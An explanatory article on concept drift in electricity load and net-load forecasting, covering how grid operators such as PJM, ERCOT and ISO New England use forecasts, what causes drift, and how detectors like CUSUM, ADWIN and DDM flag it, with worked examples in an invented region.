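# Concept drift and automatic retraining in power grid forecasting

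## What grid forecasts are for and how they are run

Grid operators, the companies that run electricity transmission or distribution networks, use statistical models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. These models learn rules from past data, and the rules become outdated as conditions change. For example, as households install solar panels and data centres open, a hot afternoon no longer brings the same demand as it did three years earlier. Statisticians call a lasting change in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it forecasts "concept drift". The usual remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again to newer data. Operators can also let software retrain the model and put it into service without human approval. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on what the forecasts are used for and how much harm a bad one can do.

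### Why the grid needs forecasts

Because wires store almost no energy, power plants and batteries have to supply, second by second, what customers draw plus what the network loses as heat. When customers draw more than the plants supply, the spinning generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard value, 60 hertz in North America. When customers draw less, the frequency rises. A large enough deviation makes protective equipment disconnect generators or whole districts, and one disconnection can set off the next. PJM operates the grid for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, therefore requires PJM to keep its imbalance from exceeding a set limit for more than 30 minutes at a stretch (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations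 Report*).

Automatic controls correct the imbalance from one second to the next, but they can only call on plants that are already running or ready to start. A large steam plant may need many hours to warm up, so someone has to decide the day before whether tomorrow evening will need it. Engineers call this decision unit commitment. Closer to the hour, dispatch software tells each running plant how much to produce. PJM (2023) uses its load forecast for both, and also when it decides whether an owner may take a plant or a line out of service for repairs. ("Load" is the industry's word for demand.)

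PJM forecasts ten zones separately because the flow on each line depends on where people use power as well as how much. Dispatch software calculates those flows and shifts production between plants when a line would overload. A line can still overload if the forecast gets total demand right but divides it wrongly between two cities.

Most of these decisions depend on net load, which is demand minus the wind and solar output that serves it. Other power plants must cover this remainder. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of demand in Texas, uses this definition in its rules for buying reserve. Net load is harder to forecast than demand because it combines the errors of the demand, wind and solar forecasts. Rooftop solar panels add to the difficulty because their output never passes a grid operator's meter and appears only as lower demand. PJM's charts of April days in its Mid-Atlantic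 region show midday load falling as customers installed more panels.

Every forecast is somewhat wrong, so grid operators keep generating capacity or flexible demand in reserve to cover forecast errors and failures. The amount they hold depends on the size of past forecast errors. In its draft rules for 2026, ERCOT (2025) set the base amount of its fastest balancing reserve for each hour at the 95th percentile of errors from the same month in the previous two years, counting only errors where net load exceeded the forecast. Mago explains in *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT* that ERCOT used to set reserves that must respond within 10 or 30 minutes using past errors in net load forecasts made 30 minutes and six hours ahead. For 2026, ERCOT (2025) replaced that method with a probabilistic model of plant failures and net load errors together.

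Forecast errors feed directly into safety margins, as a problem with the new model soon showed. In *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026), a notice of 27 July, ERCOT disclosed that for part of the year it had bought less 10-minute and 30-minute reserve than its approved method appeared to require. Part of the cause was the way the model processed and aligned its forecast-error inputs, which made net load look less uncertain than it was. The forecasts themselves were not at fault. ERCOT (2026) had already planned to test the model's risk inputs, including net load forecast error, in its review for 2027.

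### Measuring the error

To score a forecast, a grid operator waits for the actuals, the measured values for the hours in question. Write *f* for the forecast in a given hour and *a* for the actual. The error is *a* − *f*, positive when the forecast was too low. Two averages over *n* hours do most of the work:

- Mean absolute error = (1/*n*) × the sum of |*a* − *f*|. This is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.
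- Bias = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*a* − *f*). This keeps the sign, so that errors in opposite directions cancel.

A forecast that is 300 MW too high in one hour and 300 MW too low in the next has a mean absolute error of 300 MW and a bias of zero. If it is 300 MW too low in both hours, the mean absolute error is the same but the bias is 300 MW. Grid operators mostly publish mean absolute error as a percentage of load. ISO New England aims for 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August, according to Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*. PJM's error averaged 1.60% in July 2026.

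An average error over all hours can hide larger errors in the hours that matter most. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives an error for June 2026 of 1.63% over all hours but 2.09% at the daily peak. The gap was smaller in July, when the error at the peak was 1.77%, but on four days that month PJM's forecast for the peak hour was between 3.4% and 4.0% too low. On one of those days, the error over all hours was only 0.05%. PJM reports these daily errors with their sign, so forecasts that were too high in some hours presumably cancelled forecasts that were too low in others.

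A published score also mixes several kinds of error. If tomorrow is three degrees hotter than meteorologists expected, the demand forecast will be wrong even if the demand model is excellent. ERCOT separates weather error from model error with a backcast, described on its *Load Forecast* page. Staff rerun the current model with the weather that actually occurred and compare the result with actual load. The remaining error comes from the model. Checking whether a model has gone stale requires something like a backcast, because the ordinary score also rises in a month of poor weather forecasts.

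### Why a forecast that is too low costs more

If the forecast for a hot evening is 3% too high, the grid operator starts a plant or two that it did not need, which wastes money on fuel. PJM was in roughly this position in late January 2026, when it overestimated load during a winter storm that still brought some of its highest peaks ever, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page. Surplus generation causes other problems on a mild, sunny day, but on a peak day it is safer to forecast too high than too low.

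If the forecast turns out to be 3% too low, it is too late to start the plants that could have helped, because they needed a start order that morning. The grid operator is left with fast and expensive generation, imports if the neighbours have any to spare, the reserve, and requests to large customers to cut their use. If those are not enough, it has to disconnect people.

ERCOT's daily risk rating counts only forecast errors that would leave the grid short of power. Its *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades the potential error two days ahead, counting load and net load only when the forecast may be too low, and wind and solar only when it may be too high. A potential net load error above 4,000 MW gets the highest risk grade, which ERCOT gave to the peak hours of 10 September 2026.

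Heat makes the problem worse because demand is most sensitive to temperature when the grid has the least spare capacity. In 2021–22, PJM's load changed by about 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit on hot weekdays, compared with about 400 MW per degree at the temperatures where load was least sensitive. On a hot weekday, a temperature forecast two degrees too low therefore makes the load forecast more than 5,000 MW too low. Smoker and Kimmel attribute all four of July's low load forecasts at least partly to temperatures that were higher than forecast.

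On one of those days, 8 July, two forecast errors both left PJM with less power to spare than expected. Load was higher than forecast at the peak, and in the evening more than 1,000 MW of solar output faded earlier than forecast. PJM then approved five shortage cases, which are dispatch calculations that find too little reserve, for the intervals between 18:45 and 19:05. Three days earlier, solar output had fallen by about 2,400 MW within 25 minutes, with a similar result. Forecast error is only one of several causes of shortage. On 15 July PJM approved ten shortage cases even though its load forecast had been too high at the peak, and Smoker and Kimmel cite exports, a lack of generation and a 900 MW ramp at 20:00. Monthly accuracy figures don't show how often forecast error was the deciding cause.

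### One forecast from start to finish

PJM's 2023 account of its forecasting is detailed enough for a reader to trace one forecast through the system, such as the load at 5 p.m. tomorrow.

To forecast load, PJM buys weather forecasts from three vendors and takes a weighted average, adjusting the weights according to each vendor's recent accuracy. It combines this average with past metered load, past weather observations, the day of the week and a flag for holidays.

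PJM feeds these inputs to a group of models. Several are neural networks, programs that learn a flexible curve from examples. One uses plain temperature, another uses an index that includes humidity, and others suit sudden changes in the weather. Pattern-matching programs search the archive for past days that resemble tomorrow. PJM also combines the models' outputs into weighted averages. The whole set runs every hour and forecasts the next seven days.

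Control-room operators, the on-shift staff who use the forecasts to run the grid, can then change the forecast throughout the day, with support from PJM's forecasting team. The resulting forecast is one input to the decision about which plants to start.

On the day the power is delivered, PJM switches to a second forecast, which covers the next six hours. Every five minutes, it fits a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, that joins the latest measured loads to the hourly forecast. Dispatch software uses this curve to set the output of each plant. Because the curve starts from measured loads, an error in the hourly forecast has little effect on the next five minutes but its full effect a few hours out.

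PJM's forecasting team reviews the errors every day and writes an explanation of them every month. For the daily peak, PJM scores the forecast as it stood at 18:00 the evening before. By then it may contain errors from the weather vendors and the models, as well as changes by control-room operators that improved or worsened it. PJM lists backcasts and "routine neural net training" among its ways of reducing error, so retraining was already routine in 2023.

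### What grid operators have in service

Grid operators have long used machine learning to forecast demand. Zheng calls load forecasting the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations and notes that ISO New England has used neural networks for it for more than 20 years. The hourly load forecast was one of PJM's first uses of machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two narrower tools that the company uses, one to forecast how much charge the batteries on its grid hold and another to forecast how much power large flexible customers will draw.

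ERCOT's tool for flexible customers comes closest to fast, routine retraining. Texas has large loads, most of them cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their consumption within minutes when power becomes expensive. Miners drew about 3,700 MW in early 2025. In *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, Butler (2025) explains that ERCOT forecasts these loads from five minutes to seven days ahead, using a set of machine-learning models that it trains afresh at the start of every day. Butler mentions no step at which a person approves the new models, but the tool only supplements the main load forecast, so a badly trained model would do limited harm. For the main forecast, ERCOT runs several models side by side, publishes the output of each and marks which one it was using at the time, so outsiders can check the choice afterwards.

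Such models need people to maintain them. ERCOT warns that models need continuous tuning because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast, and that much of the company's data is incomplete or inconsistent. PJM's staff built a model to forecast the power exchanged with neighbouring grids, and it tested very well on some of the connections. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that PJM dropped the model because nobody had the job of evaluating and maintaining it. Automatic retraining would probably appeal to a company in that position.

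More uses are coming. *Building Trust in LLMs* (Parran) lists uses for MISO, the grid operator for 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, that include predicting the uncertainty of net load so that reserve can vary with it. The safety margin would then depend on another learned model. In October 2026, PJM's chief strategy officer counted better forecasting among the promising uses but ruled out autonomous operation of the grid. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes the operator's discretion as "more important than ever".

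### An invented region

A hypothetical region has an average demand of 10,000 MW. Its forecast has a mean absolute error of 200 MW, or 2% of average demand, which is close to what PJM and ISO New England report or aim for. The grid operator holds 600 MW of reserve for forecast error, separate from any reserve for plant failures.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with no bias, a mean absolute error of 200 MW corresponds to a standard deviation of about 250 MW. Demand then exceeds the forecast by more than 600 MW in roughly 0.8% of hours, or 73 hours a year. In those hours the reserve does not cover the error, and operators have to find power elsewhere.

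Suppose new data centres add 100 MW to demand around the clock and the model is not updated. Its forecasts will then have a bias of 100 MW, meaning they are too low by that amount on average. The mean absolute error rises only from 200 to about 216 MW, which an engineer could attribute to a month of unusual weather, but the number of hours in which the error exceeds the reserve rises from 73 to about 200 a year. Real errors do not follow the bell curve exactly and tend to be largest on very hot or very cold days, so more of those 200 hours would probably fall when spare plants and help from neighbouring grids are hardest to find.

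## What concept drift is and what only looks like it

Engineers fit a forecasting model to past pairs of inputs, X (the temperature, the hour, the day of the week), and results, Y (the quantity the model forecasts, such as load). P(X) is the probability of each combination of inputs, such as how often a summer afternoon reaches 95 degrees Fahrenheit. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how likely each load is for a given combination of inputs. Concept drift is a lasting change in P(Y|X). Input shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same.

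Rooftop solar causes concept drift. In the invented region, net load might be 9,000 MW on a sunny Saturday at 1 p.m. and 75 degrees. Households then install 600 MW of panels, which run at 70% of capacity at that hour. Net load under the same conditions is now 8,580 MW, and a model fitted to the older data forecasts 420 MW too much. A hot summer, by contrast, causes input shift. There may be twice as many 95-degree afternoons as usual, but if the load on those afternoons is the same as in past years, a model that fits the relation well at 95 degrees needs no change.

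Terminology varies between authors. Riege, Koppenhagen and Nöbel call a change in a model's inputs "data drift" in *Scalable AI for the continuous improvement of energy forecasts*.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden when a large factory closes, a data centre switches on, or a government sends office workers home, as many did in 2020. The old data immediately become misleading, and there is very little new data to replace them.

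Gradual drift is harder to see. ISO New England (2023) reported that the capacity of rooftop and other small solar systems in its region grew from almost nothing before 2013 to nearly 6,000 MW in 2023. That is about 600 MW a year, or less than 2 MW a day, which is too little to notice in any single day's forecast error in a region whose summer peak was about 26,000 MW in 2018.

Cryptocurrency mining in Texas is an example of recurring drift. Large customers there pay transmission charges based on their use during the highest-demand interval of each month from June to September, so miners try to switch off then. Butler reports that in these months their consumption can fall dramatically from early afternoon. In the rest of the year it usually varies little during the day, although miners may still cut back sharply when solar output fades and prices spike. An ERCOT model fitted only to spring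 data would therefore be wrong in June, as would a summer-only model in October. Last summer's data are more useful in June than last month's, which is a problem for any retraining scheme that simply prefers recent data.

### Drift as a missing input

Much of this drift exists only because the model lacks an input. Write *d*(X) for the average demand at a given temperature and hour, *C* for the installed solar capacity and *g*(X) for the average output of one megawatt of panels. Then

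average net load given X = *d*(X) − *C* × *g*(X).

If X contains only the temperature and the hour, growth in *C* causes concept drift, because the left-hand side falls every year, most around noon and not at all at night. If the grid operator adds *C* and a solar forecast to the inputs, the relation stays the same and only the inputs change, so the growth causes input shift instead.

ISO New England did something like this in 2019, when it began to include the effect of small solar systems in the models behind its daily load forecast. According to its *Solar Power Impact*, the estimates improved but still go wrong when cloud cover differs from the forecast. The effect is now so large that midday demand in New England fell below overnight demand on 106 days in 2024, as Ocean State Media's *In 2024, Solar Contributed to the New England Grid Like Never Before* reports.

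*Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) tests the effect of the missing solar data by comparing two neural networks of the same design on hourly residential data from Houston, with realistic solar profiles added. Both networks received the past week of net load, and one also received past solar output, a simple forecast of the next hour's output and a flag for the presence of panels. The network with the solar inputs gave steadier forecasts, while a network given only net load tends to make large errors around noon and during fast ramps. The test covered forecasts only one hour ahead and used simulated solar output, so it is better evidence that missing solar data causes errors than of how much a grid operator would gain by adding it.

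Adding the input doesn't always fix the problem, because *C* keeps rising past anything in the training data. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, point out that some methods, such as decision trees, group and average past values. Their forecasts can never leave the range of loads already observed. Linear regression and neural networks can extrapolate, but not necessarily well. A grid operator that uses decision trees would do better to forecast solar output separately and subtract it.

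Some missing inputs are very hard to measure. Butler notes that to forecast the Texas miners' demand in summer, ERCOT has to predict when market participants expect the monthly peak, which may differ from when it actually occurs. ERCOT works around this by ranking recent and forecast days by load. If a coming day ranks in the top 11, ERCOT uses a separate demand curve fitted to past days when miners responded strongly.

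Electricity prices are another example. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares 2020, when a larger share of solar power coincided with lower prices, with the 2022 energy crisis, when even high solar output did not consistently bring prices down. Fuel prices were probably among the model's missing inputs.

### Heat pumps, electric cars and data centres

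Heat pumps change how strongly demand responds to cold. If 50,000 homes in the invented region replace gas boilers with heat pumps that draw an average of 1 kW at 45 degrees and 3 kW at 15 degrees, an old model's forecast will be 50 MW too low on a 45-degree day and 150 MW too low on a 15-degree day. Adding the past month's average error to each forecast would not properly correct either day's forecast. Electric cars mostly change when people use power, and a new night-time tariff can move their charging from early evening to midnight within a few weeks.

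Both matter most on local networks, where a few streets of similar households may all draw power at once. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) describes how coincident peaks sharpen as these devices spread, and argues that a model with a good average score has limited value there if it performs poorly when demand is high. Riege and colleagues name heat pumps and newly built plants with short data histories as causes of rising forecast errors.

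Data centres add demand that depends much less on the weather. Dominion Energy, a utility whose network is part of PJM's grid, supplies about 5,000 MW of data-centre demand. According to *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026), this demand makes up 15–20% of the total on Dominion's system and responds relatively little to temperature outside summer.

The load of an established data centre is fairly easy to forecast. In *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations*, Markovic (2025) tested day-ahead forecasts at four British sites, refitting the models every day to the previous 180 days. The mean absolute error from August to December was between 0.5% and 0.8% at the two steadiest sites and between 1.9% and 2.9% at the other two. The choice of model made little difference. In one set of forecasts, a simple rule that carried past load forward had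 an error of 0.9%, against 0.7% for machine learning. But Markovic also shows load falling by 68% within two hours and by 58% within one. These results are for single sites and don't show how much data centres have added to the error of a whole region's forecast.

New and growing sites are the larger problem, because the model has no history for them and the size of a site's grid connection is a poor guide to its demand. According to Butler's figures, as of early 2025 a group of Texas data centres approved to draw 2,805 MW had never drawn more than about half of that, so adding the approved amount to a forecast would have made it worse.

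In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level about data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven actions, none of them mandatory, which mainly concern electrical models, studies, commissioning and communication rather than short-term forecasts. In one of them, NERC asks planners to treat growth of such a load, or its conversion to a significantly different use, as a change that triggers new reliability studies. Either change would probably be concept drift for a load model. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) cites experts in the ERCOT region who say that some sites switched from data centre to cryptocurrency mine after their approval. Such a site keeps the same grid connection, but its load now falls when power is expensive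 because the mine shuts down.

The guideline warns that a grid operator that leaves large loads out of its short-term forecasts could start too few power plants and have to disconnect customers. It recommends getting forecasts for five minutes to seven days ahead from whoever controls the site. That seems right, because a data centre's owner knows that a new hall opens on Monday, whereas retraining can only account for the hall's load after it shows up in the data.

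### Upgrades to the weather model

Demand models also depend on weather forecasts, and meteorologists sometimes improve the models that produce those forecasts. Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* that a sudden change in the accuracy of weather forecasts or measured loads can degrade a model that uses them.

Whether an upgrade to the weather forecasts causes drift depends on how the demand model was trained. If engineers fitted it to observed temperatures, better weather forecasts simply improve its load forecasts. If they fitted it to archived weather forecasts, the fit also reflects the errors in those forecasts. When a forecast temperature is well above average, part of the excess is usually forecast error, so the best-fitting model responds less to it than it would to an observed temperature that high.

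To see the size of this effect, suppose that summer demand in the invented region rises by 100 MW per degree, afternoon temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the weather forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best linear model multiplies each forecast departure from the average temperature by 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, so its demand forecast rises by 86 MW per forecast degree. If an upgrade then halves the standard deviation of the weather error to 1 degree, the best multiplier becomes 25/(25 + 1), or 0.96, and the best response becomes 96 MW per forecast degree.

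So P(Y|X) has changed, yet the old load model's mean absolute error falls from 200 MW to about 160 MW. Retraining would lower it only to about 155 MW. The remaining problem is at the temperature extremes. On a day forecast to be 10 degrees hotter than average, the old load model's forecast is now about 100 MW too low on average, a bias it didn't have before the upgrade. Retraining is worthwhile here, preferably on past weather forecasts that the supplier has recomputed with the new weather model. Otherwise the training data will mostly reflect the old weather model.

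### Hard cases

**An unprecedented cold spell** is at least input shift, because the inputs have moved outside the training data. Nobody can say whether P(Y|X) has changed as well, because there are no earlier observations at that temperature. Kok and colleagues give a similar example with wind: if forecast wind speeds exceed those in the training data, the model may not be able to predict whether wind farms will produce a lot of power or shut down for safety. Retraining the day before cannot help unless someone finds data from an older cold spell to include. Control-room operators need more reserve and a warning that the model is extrapolating. Afterwards, engineers should keep the new observations in the training data for years, because such observations are rare.

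A public holiday can cause a large forecast error without concept drift. Demand on a holiday Monday is far below that of an ordinary Monday, and a model without a calendar would miss the drop, even though the relation between holidays and demand hasn't changed and the date was known in advance. The solution is to add a holiday flag, as ERCOT and PJM both do. Retraining a model without the flag on that week would lower its forecast for the following Monday.

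If the meter at a 50 MW substation sticks at zero, recorded load falls by up to 50 MW at every temperature and hour, and the errors look just like sudden concept drift, even though actual load hasn't changed. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists sensor wear and replaced equipment among the causes of data drift, but a fault in the recorded load also changes the apparent relation between the model's inputs and load. Retraining would make the forecasts worse, because the new model would reproduce the fault and forecast too little load. Engineers should repair the meter and remove or reconstruct its faulty readings.

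**A planned outage.** A steelworks that closes for two weeks of maintenance does change demand at a given temperature and hour, but the change has a known end date. By the time a retrained model had adjusted, the works would be about to reopen. The schedule belongs in the forecast as an input or a manual correction. Grid operators may not have it: NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) found that they review planned outages of power lines and generators but not of large loads. Maintenance on the network itself can shift load from one substation to another, and for this reason Kok and colleagues want the training data for a local forecast to correspond to a fixed network layout. (Load that a grid operator has itself curtailed raises a different problem, because the forecast was part of the cause.)

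Unplanned interruptions call for the same caution. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a Dominion power line led data centres to switch about 3,800 MW to backup power, the largest such event in PJM, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The data from those hours are useful for studying how data centres react to faults, but they are poor evidence of what the same sites will draw on an ordinary afternoon.

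Kok and colleagues observe that correcting a systematic measurement bias can make forecasts worse if the model was trained on the biased data. For example, if a temperature sensor has read 2 degrees low for years, the model has learned to pair a reading of 88 with the load of a 90-degree day. After a technician fixes the sensor, it reads 90 on a 90-degree day, and the model forecasts the load of a 92-degree day. If load rises by 100 MW per degree, that forecast is 200 MW too high. If the sensor had read 2 degrees high instead, the repair would have made the forecast 200 MW too low.

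Customers behave as before, but P(Y|X) has changed because X is the recorded temperature, which the sensor repair raised by 2 degrees. This meets the definition of concept drift, and retraining is the right response if engineers first add 2 degrees to the old readings. Otherwise, a model trained on half old and half new readings would average the two relationships, and its forecasts would be off by about 100 MW on every hot day. Until the new model is ready, the grid operator can subtract 2 degrees from the sensor's readings before feeding them to the old model. Both corrections depend on the technician telling the forecasting team about the repair.

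### Drift without loss of accuracy, and the reverse

Degradation is a fall in accuracy. Drift does not always cause it, and it can have other causes. If households install heat pumps between May and September, the relation between temperature and demand changes on cold nights, but the forecast errors will not reflect this until the weather turns cold. Changes can also cancel each other out. If a new data centre adds 100 MW around the clock and new solar panels remove 100 MW at noon, the noon forecast stays accurate but the night forecast is 100 MW too low. After the weather-model upgrade, the average score improved despite drift.

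A month of poor weather forecasts lowers accuracy without drift. ERCOT's backcast, which uses the actual weather, removes that error but not the effect of input shift. A model that was always less accurate at 100 degrees than at 80 will have a worse backcast in a hot summer even if nothing about customers has changed. To tell input shift from drift, an engineer has to compare this summer's errors with earlier errors at the same temperatures and hours.

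A rule that retrains the model whenever the average error rises would do so during a hot summer, when there may be nothing new to learn, and would miss the change in demand from heat pumps until the first cold week.

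## Detecting drift from forecast errors and from inputs

Engineers cannot observe a change in P(Y|X) directly, so they infer it from growing forecast errors or from inputs that differ from the training data. Drift detectors are statistical rules that make this inference automatically and raise an alarm. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but can leave a stale model in service for weeks.

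### Watching the averages

The simplest monitor is a rolling average of forecast errors. Software computes it every morning over the past 30 days, and engineers compare the result with the same weeks of earlier years. They need the bias as well as the mean absolute error, because the new data centres in the invented region hardly changed the mean absolute error.

Drift monitoring also needs separate error averages for each hour, season and forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). A 24-hour average dilutes the effect of rooftop solar, for example, which is concentrated around noon. If day-ahead errors have grown but hour-ahead errors haven't, the weather forecast is a likely cause. A fault in the demand model can produce the same pattern, because an hour-ahead forecast that starts from measured load can hide it. Rerunning the forecast with the actual weather, called a backcast,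 helps distinguish the two causes.

Splitting the errors this finely makes each average less reliable. A month contains only 30 errors for 5 p.m. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 250 MW, their average has a standard error of 250/√30, or 46 MW, so a real bias of 100 MW is only about twice the standard error. Splitting by 24 hours and three horizons also produces 72 averages to watch. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, at least one false alarm will occur in about half of all months.

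### The cumulative sum

A rolling average comes with no rule for when to raise an alarm. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has one. Ewan Page introduced it in *Continuous inspection schemes* (1954), which newer work such as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) still cites. Write *x*ₜ for the mean absolute error on day *t*. Engineers choose a reference error *μ*, which is the normal level, an allowance *k* for small rises that they are willing to ignore, and an alarm threshold *h*. The sum *S* starts at zero, and each day the software calculates

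*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm if *S*ₜ is greater than *h*. Good days pull the sum back towards zero but never below it, so a long run of good forecasts can't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

In the invented region, engineers fix the reference error at 200 MW, the allowance at 20 MW and the threshold at 200 MW. If the daily error rises to 260 MW and stays there, each day adds 260 − 200 − 20 = 40 MW. The sum reaches exactly 200 MW on day five and 240 MW on day six, when the alarm goes off. The delay depends heavily on the size of the rise:

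| Daily error from day one | Added to the sum each day | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 216 MW | −4 MW | Never |
| 230 MW | 10 MW | Day 21 |
| 260 MW | 40 MW | Day 6 |
| 300 MW | 80 MW | Day 3 |
| 400 MW | 180 MW | Day 2 |

Real errors vary from day to day, so actual alarms would come earlier or later, and this variation would occasionally set one off even at 216 MW. But the new data centres caused an error of 216 MW, which a CUSUM with these settings can barely detect. A second CUSUM on the signed error would do much better. With a reference of zero, an allowance of 50 MW and the same threshold, a bias of 100 MW adds 50 MW a day and sets off the alarm on day five. Engineers need another signed-error CUSUM to detect forecasts that are too high.

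Suppose a storm hits the region and the daily error is 300 MW for three days. The sum rises to 80, 160 and then 240 MW, and the alarm goes off on day three, in half the time it took for the lasting rise to 260 MW, even though nothing lasting has changed. When the errors return to 200 MW, the sum falls by only 20 MW a day, so it takes 12 days to return to zero unless someone resets it.

Raising the threshold to 250 MW would prevent this false alarm and delay the real one by a day, to day seven, but a fourth day of storm would still cause a false alarm. No threshold can reliably separate a storm from a lasting change, because both may produce the same errors for the first few days.

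The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that needs no fixed reference. It replaces *μ* with the average of all errors so far, which can be written *x̄*ₜ, and keeps a running total

*m*ₜ = *m*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *x̄*ₜ − *k*.

The alarm goes off when *m*ₜ exceeds its lowest value to date by more than *h*. Measuring from the lowest value does the same job as the reset to zero in a CUSUM. The moving average is convenient, but it also includes the new, larger errors, which raise the baseline. After 100 days of errors at 200 MW, a rise to 260 MW still sets off the alarm on the sixth day of larger errors. After only ten days in service, the same rise sets it off on the tenth day, which is a drawback because a newly retrained model's errors most need watching.

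### ADWIN, DDM and KSWIN

Machine-learning researchers have developed other detectors, mostly for software that sorts items into categories. Three of them appear again and again in energy studies.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, looks for the point at which recent errors began to differ from older ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare programmers from guessing how far back to look. The algorithm stores a window of *n* past errors and adds each new one. It then tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part with *n*₀ errors and a newer part with *n*₁. For each cut it compares the two averages, and it raises an alarm if they differ by at least

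ε = √((2/*m*) × *σ*² × ln(2/*δ*′)) + (2/(3*m*)) × ln(2/*δ*′).

Here *σ*² is the variance of the errors in the window, and 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁, so *m* is small whenever either part is short. The term *δ*′ is the tolerated false-alarm probability *δ* divided by *n*, because ADWIN tests many cuts. After an alarm, ADWIN deletes the older part.

The formula assumes errors between 0 and 1, so engineers in the invented region could count 1,000 MW as 1. Suppose the window holds 60 older days and 30 newer days of hourly absolute errors, with a standard deviation of 150 MW, and *δ* is 0.002. Then ε is about 57 MW, and ADWIN can just detect a rise of 60 MW after a month. If the newer part covers only six days, the averages have to differ by more than 140 MW. Bifet and Gavaldà prove that this cautious threshold limits false alarms, but the usual proof requires independent errors.

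The drift detection method (DDM) tracks how often a model's predictions are wrong. After *i* predictions, *p* is the share that were wrong and *s* is its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*). DDM stores the values of *p* and *s* from the point where their sum was lowest, as *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ. It issues a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ, and an alarm when it reaches *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ. *Data-Driven Machine Learning Models for Complex Building Energy Load Predictions* (Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program can then retrain on the data that arrived between the warning and the alarm, adding older data if there are too few.

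A load forecast is never simply right or wrong, so someone has to define a mistake. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, count any error larger than the mean absolute error plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the absolute errors). In the invented region, that limit is about 512 MW. Errors exceed it in about 4.1% of hours before the data centres open and 5.7% afterwards. DDM averages the new hours with all those since its last reset. If that reset was a year before the data centres opened, the alarm would come more than four months after the opening, assuming the counts of mistakes match these rates exactly. DDM also treats an error of 520 MW the same as one of 2,000 MW.

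A variant called EDDM measures the number of time steps between mistakes instead of the error rate. Its designers meant it to catch gradual drift sooner.

KSWIN compares whole distributions, so it can detect that errors have become more variable even if their average is the same. In the version that Derzsi and colleagues tested on heating and ventilation equipment, the software keeps 100 daily errors. It takes the latest 30 and draws another 30 at random from the older 70. For every error level, it then calculates the share of each group that lies below that level. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and KSWIN raises an alarm if this exceeds √(−ln *α*/30), which is 0.42 for their setting of *α* = 0.005. For example, if 20 of the 30 older days had errors below 200 MW and only 7 of the recent 30 did, the gap is 13/30, or 0.43, which triggers an alarm.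 Because the draw is random, a borderline case may produce an alarm on one run and none on the next. The older 70 days also come from the preceding months, so in July KSWIN compares recent errors with errors from spring.

### Why normal errors set off alarms

The usual guarantees for these detectors assume that errors are independent and that their distribution stays the same until drift occurs. Grid forecast errors violate both assumptions. In *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts*, Kazmi and Tao examined day-ahead forecasts from transmission system operators (TSOs) in 16 European countries, covering load from 2015 to 2021 and wind and solar from 2017 to 2021. The load errors were autocorrelated in every country, meaning an error at one time helps predict later errors. In most countries, the correlation also peaked at regular intervals, such as 12 hours, a day or a week.

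Autocorrelation makes a run of chance errors look like drift. If each day's 5 p.m. error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, 30 such errors carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The standard error of the monthly bias rises from 46 to 79 MW, so an average error of 100 MW becomes fairly common by chance. A detector calibrated for independent errors will raise far more false alarms than intended.

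One remedy is to subtract the predictable part of each error, here half of the previous day's error, and monitor the remainder. This restores independence but weakens the signal, because a lasting bias of 100 MW becomes 50 MW from the second day on, while the noise shrinks by only 13%. Where possible, it is better to remove the cause of the correlation. Several days of poor weather forecasts produce several days of correlated load errors, and a CUSUM on backcast errors would exclude many of them. It might not even have raised an alarm during the invented storm, unless the storm also changed how people used power.

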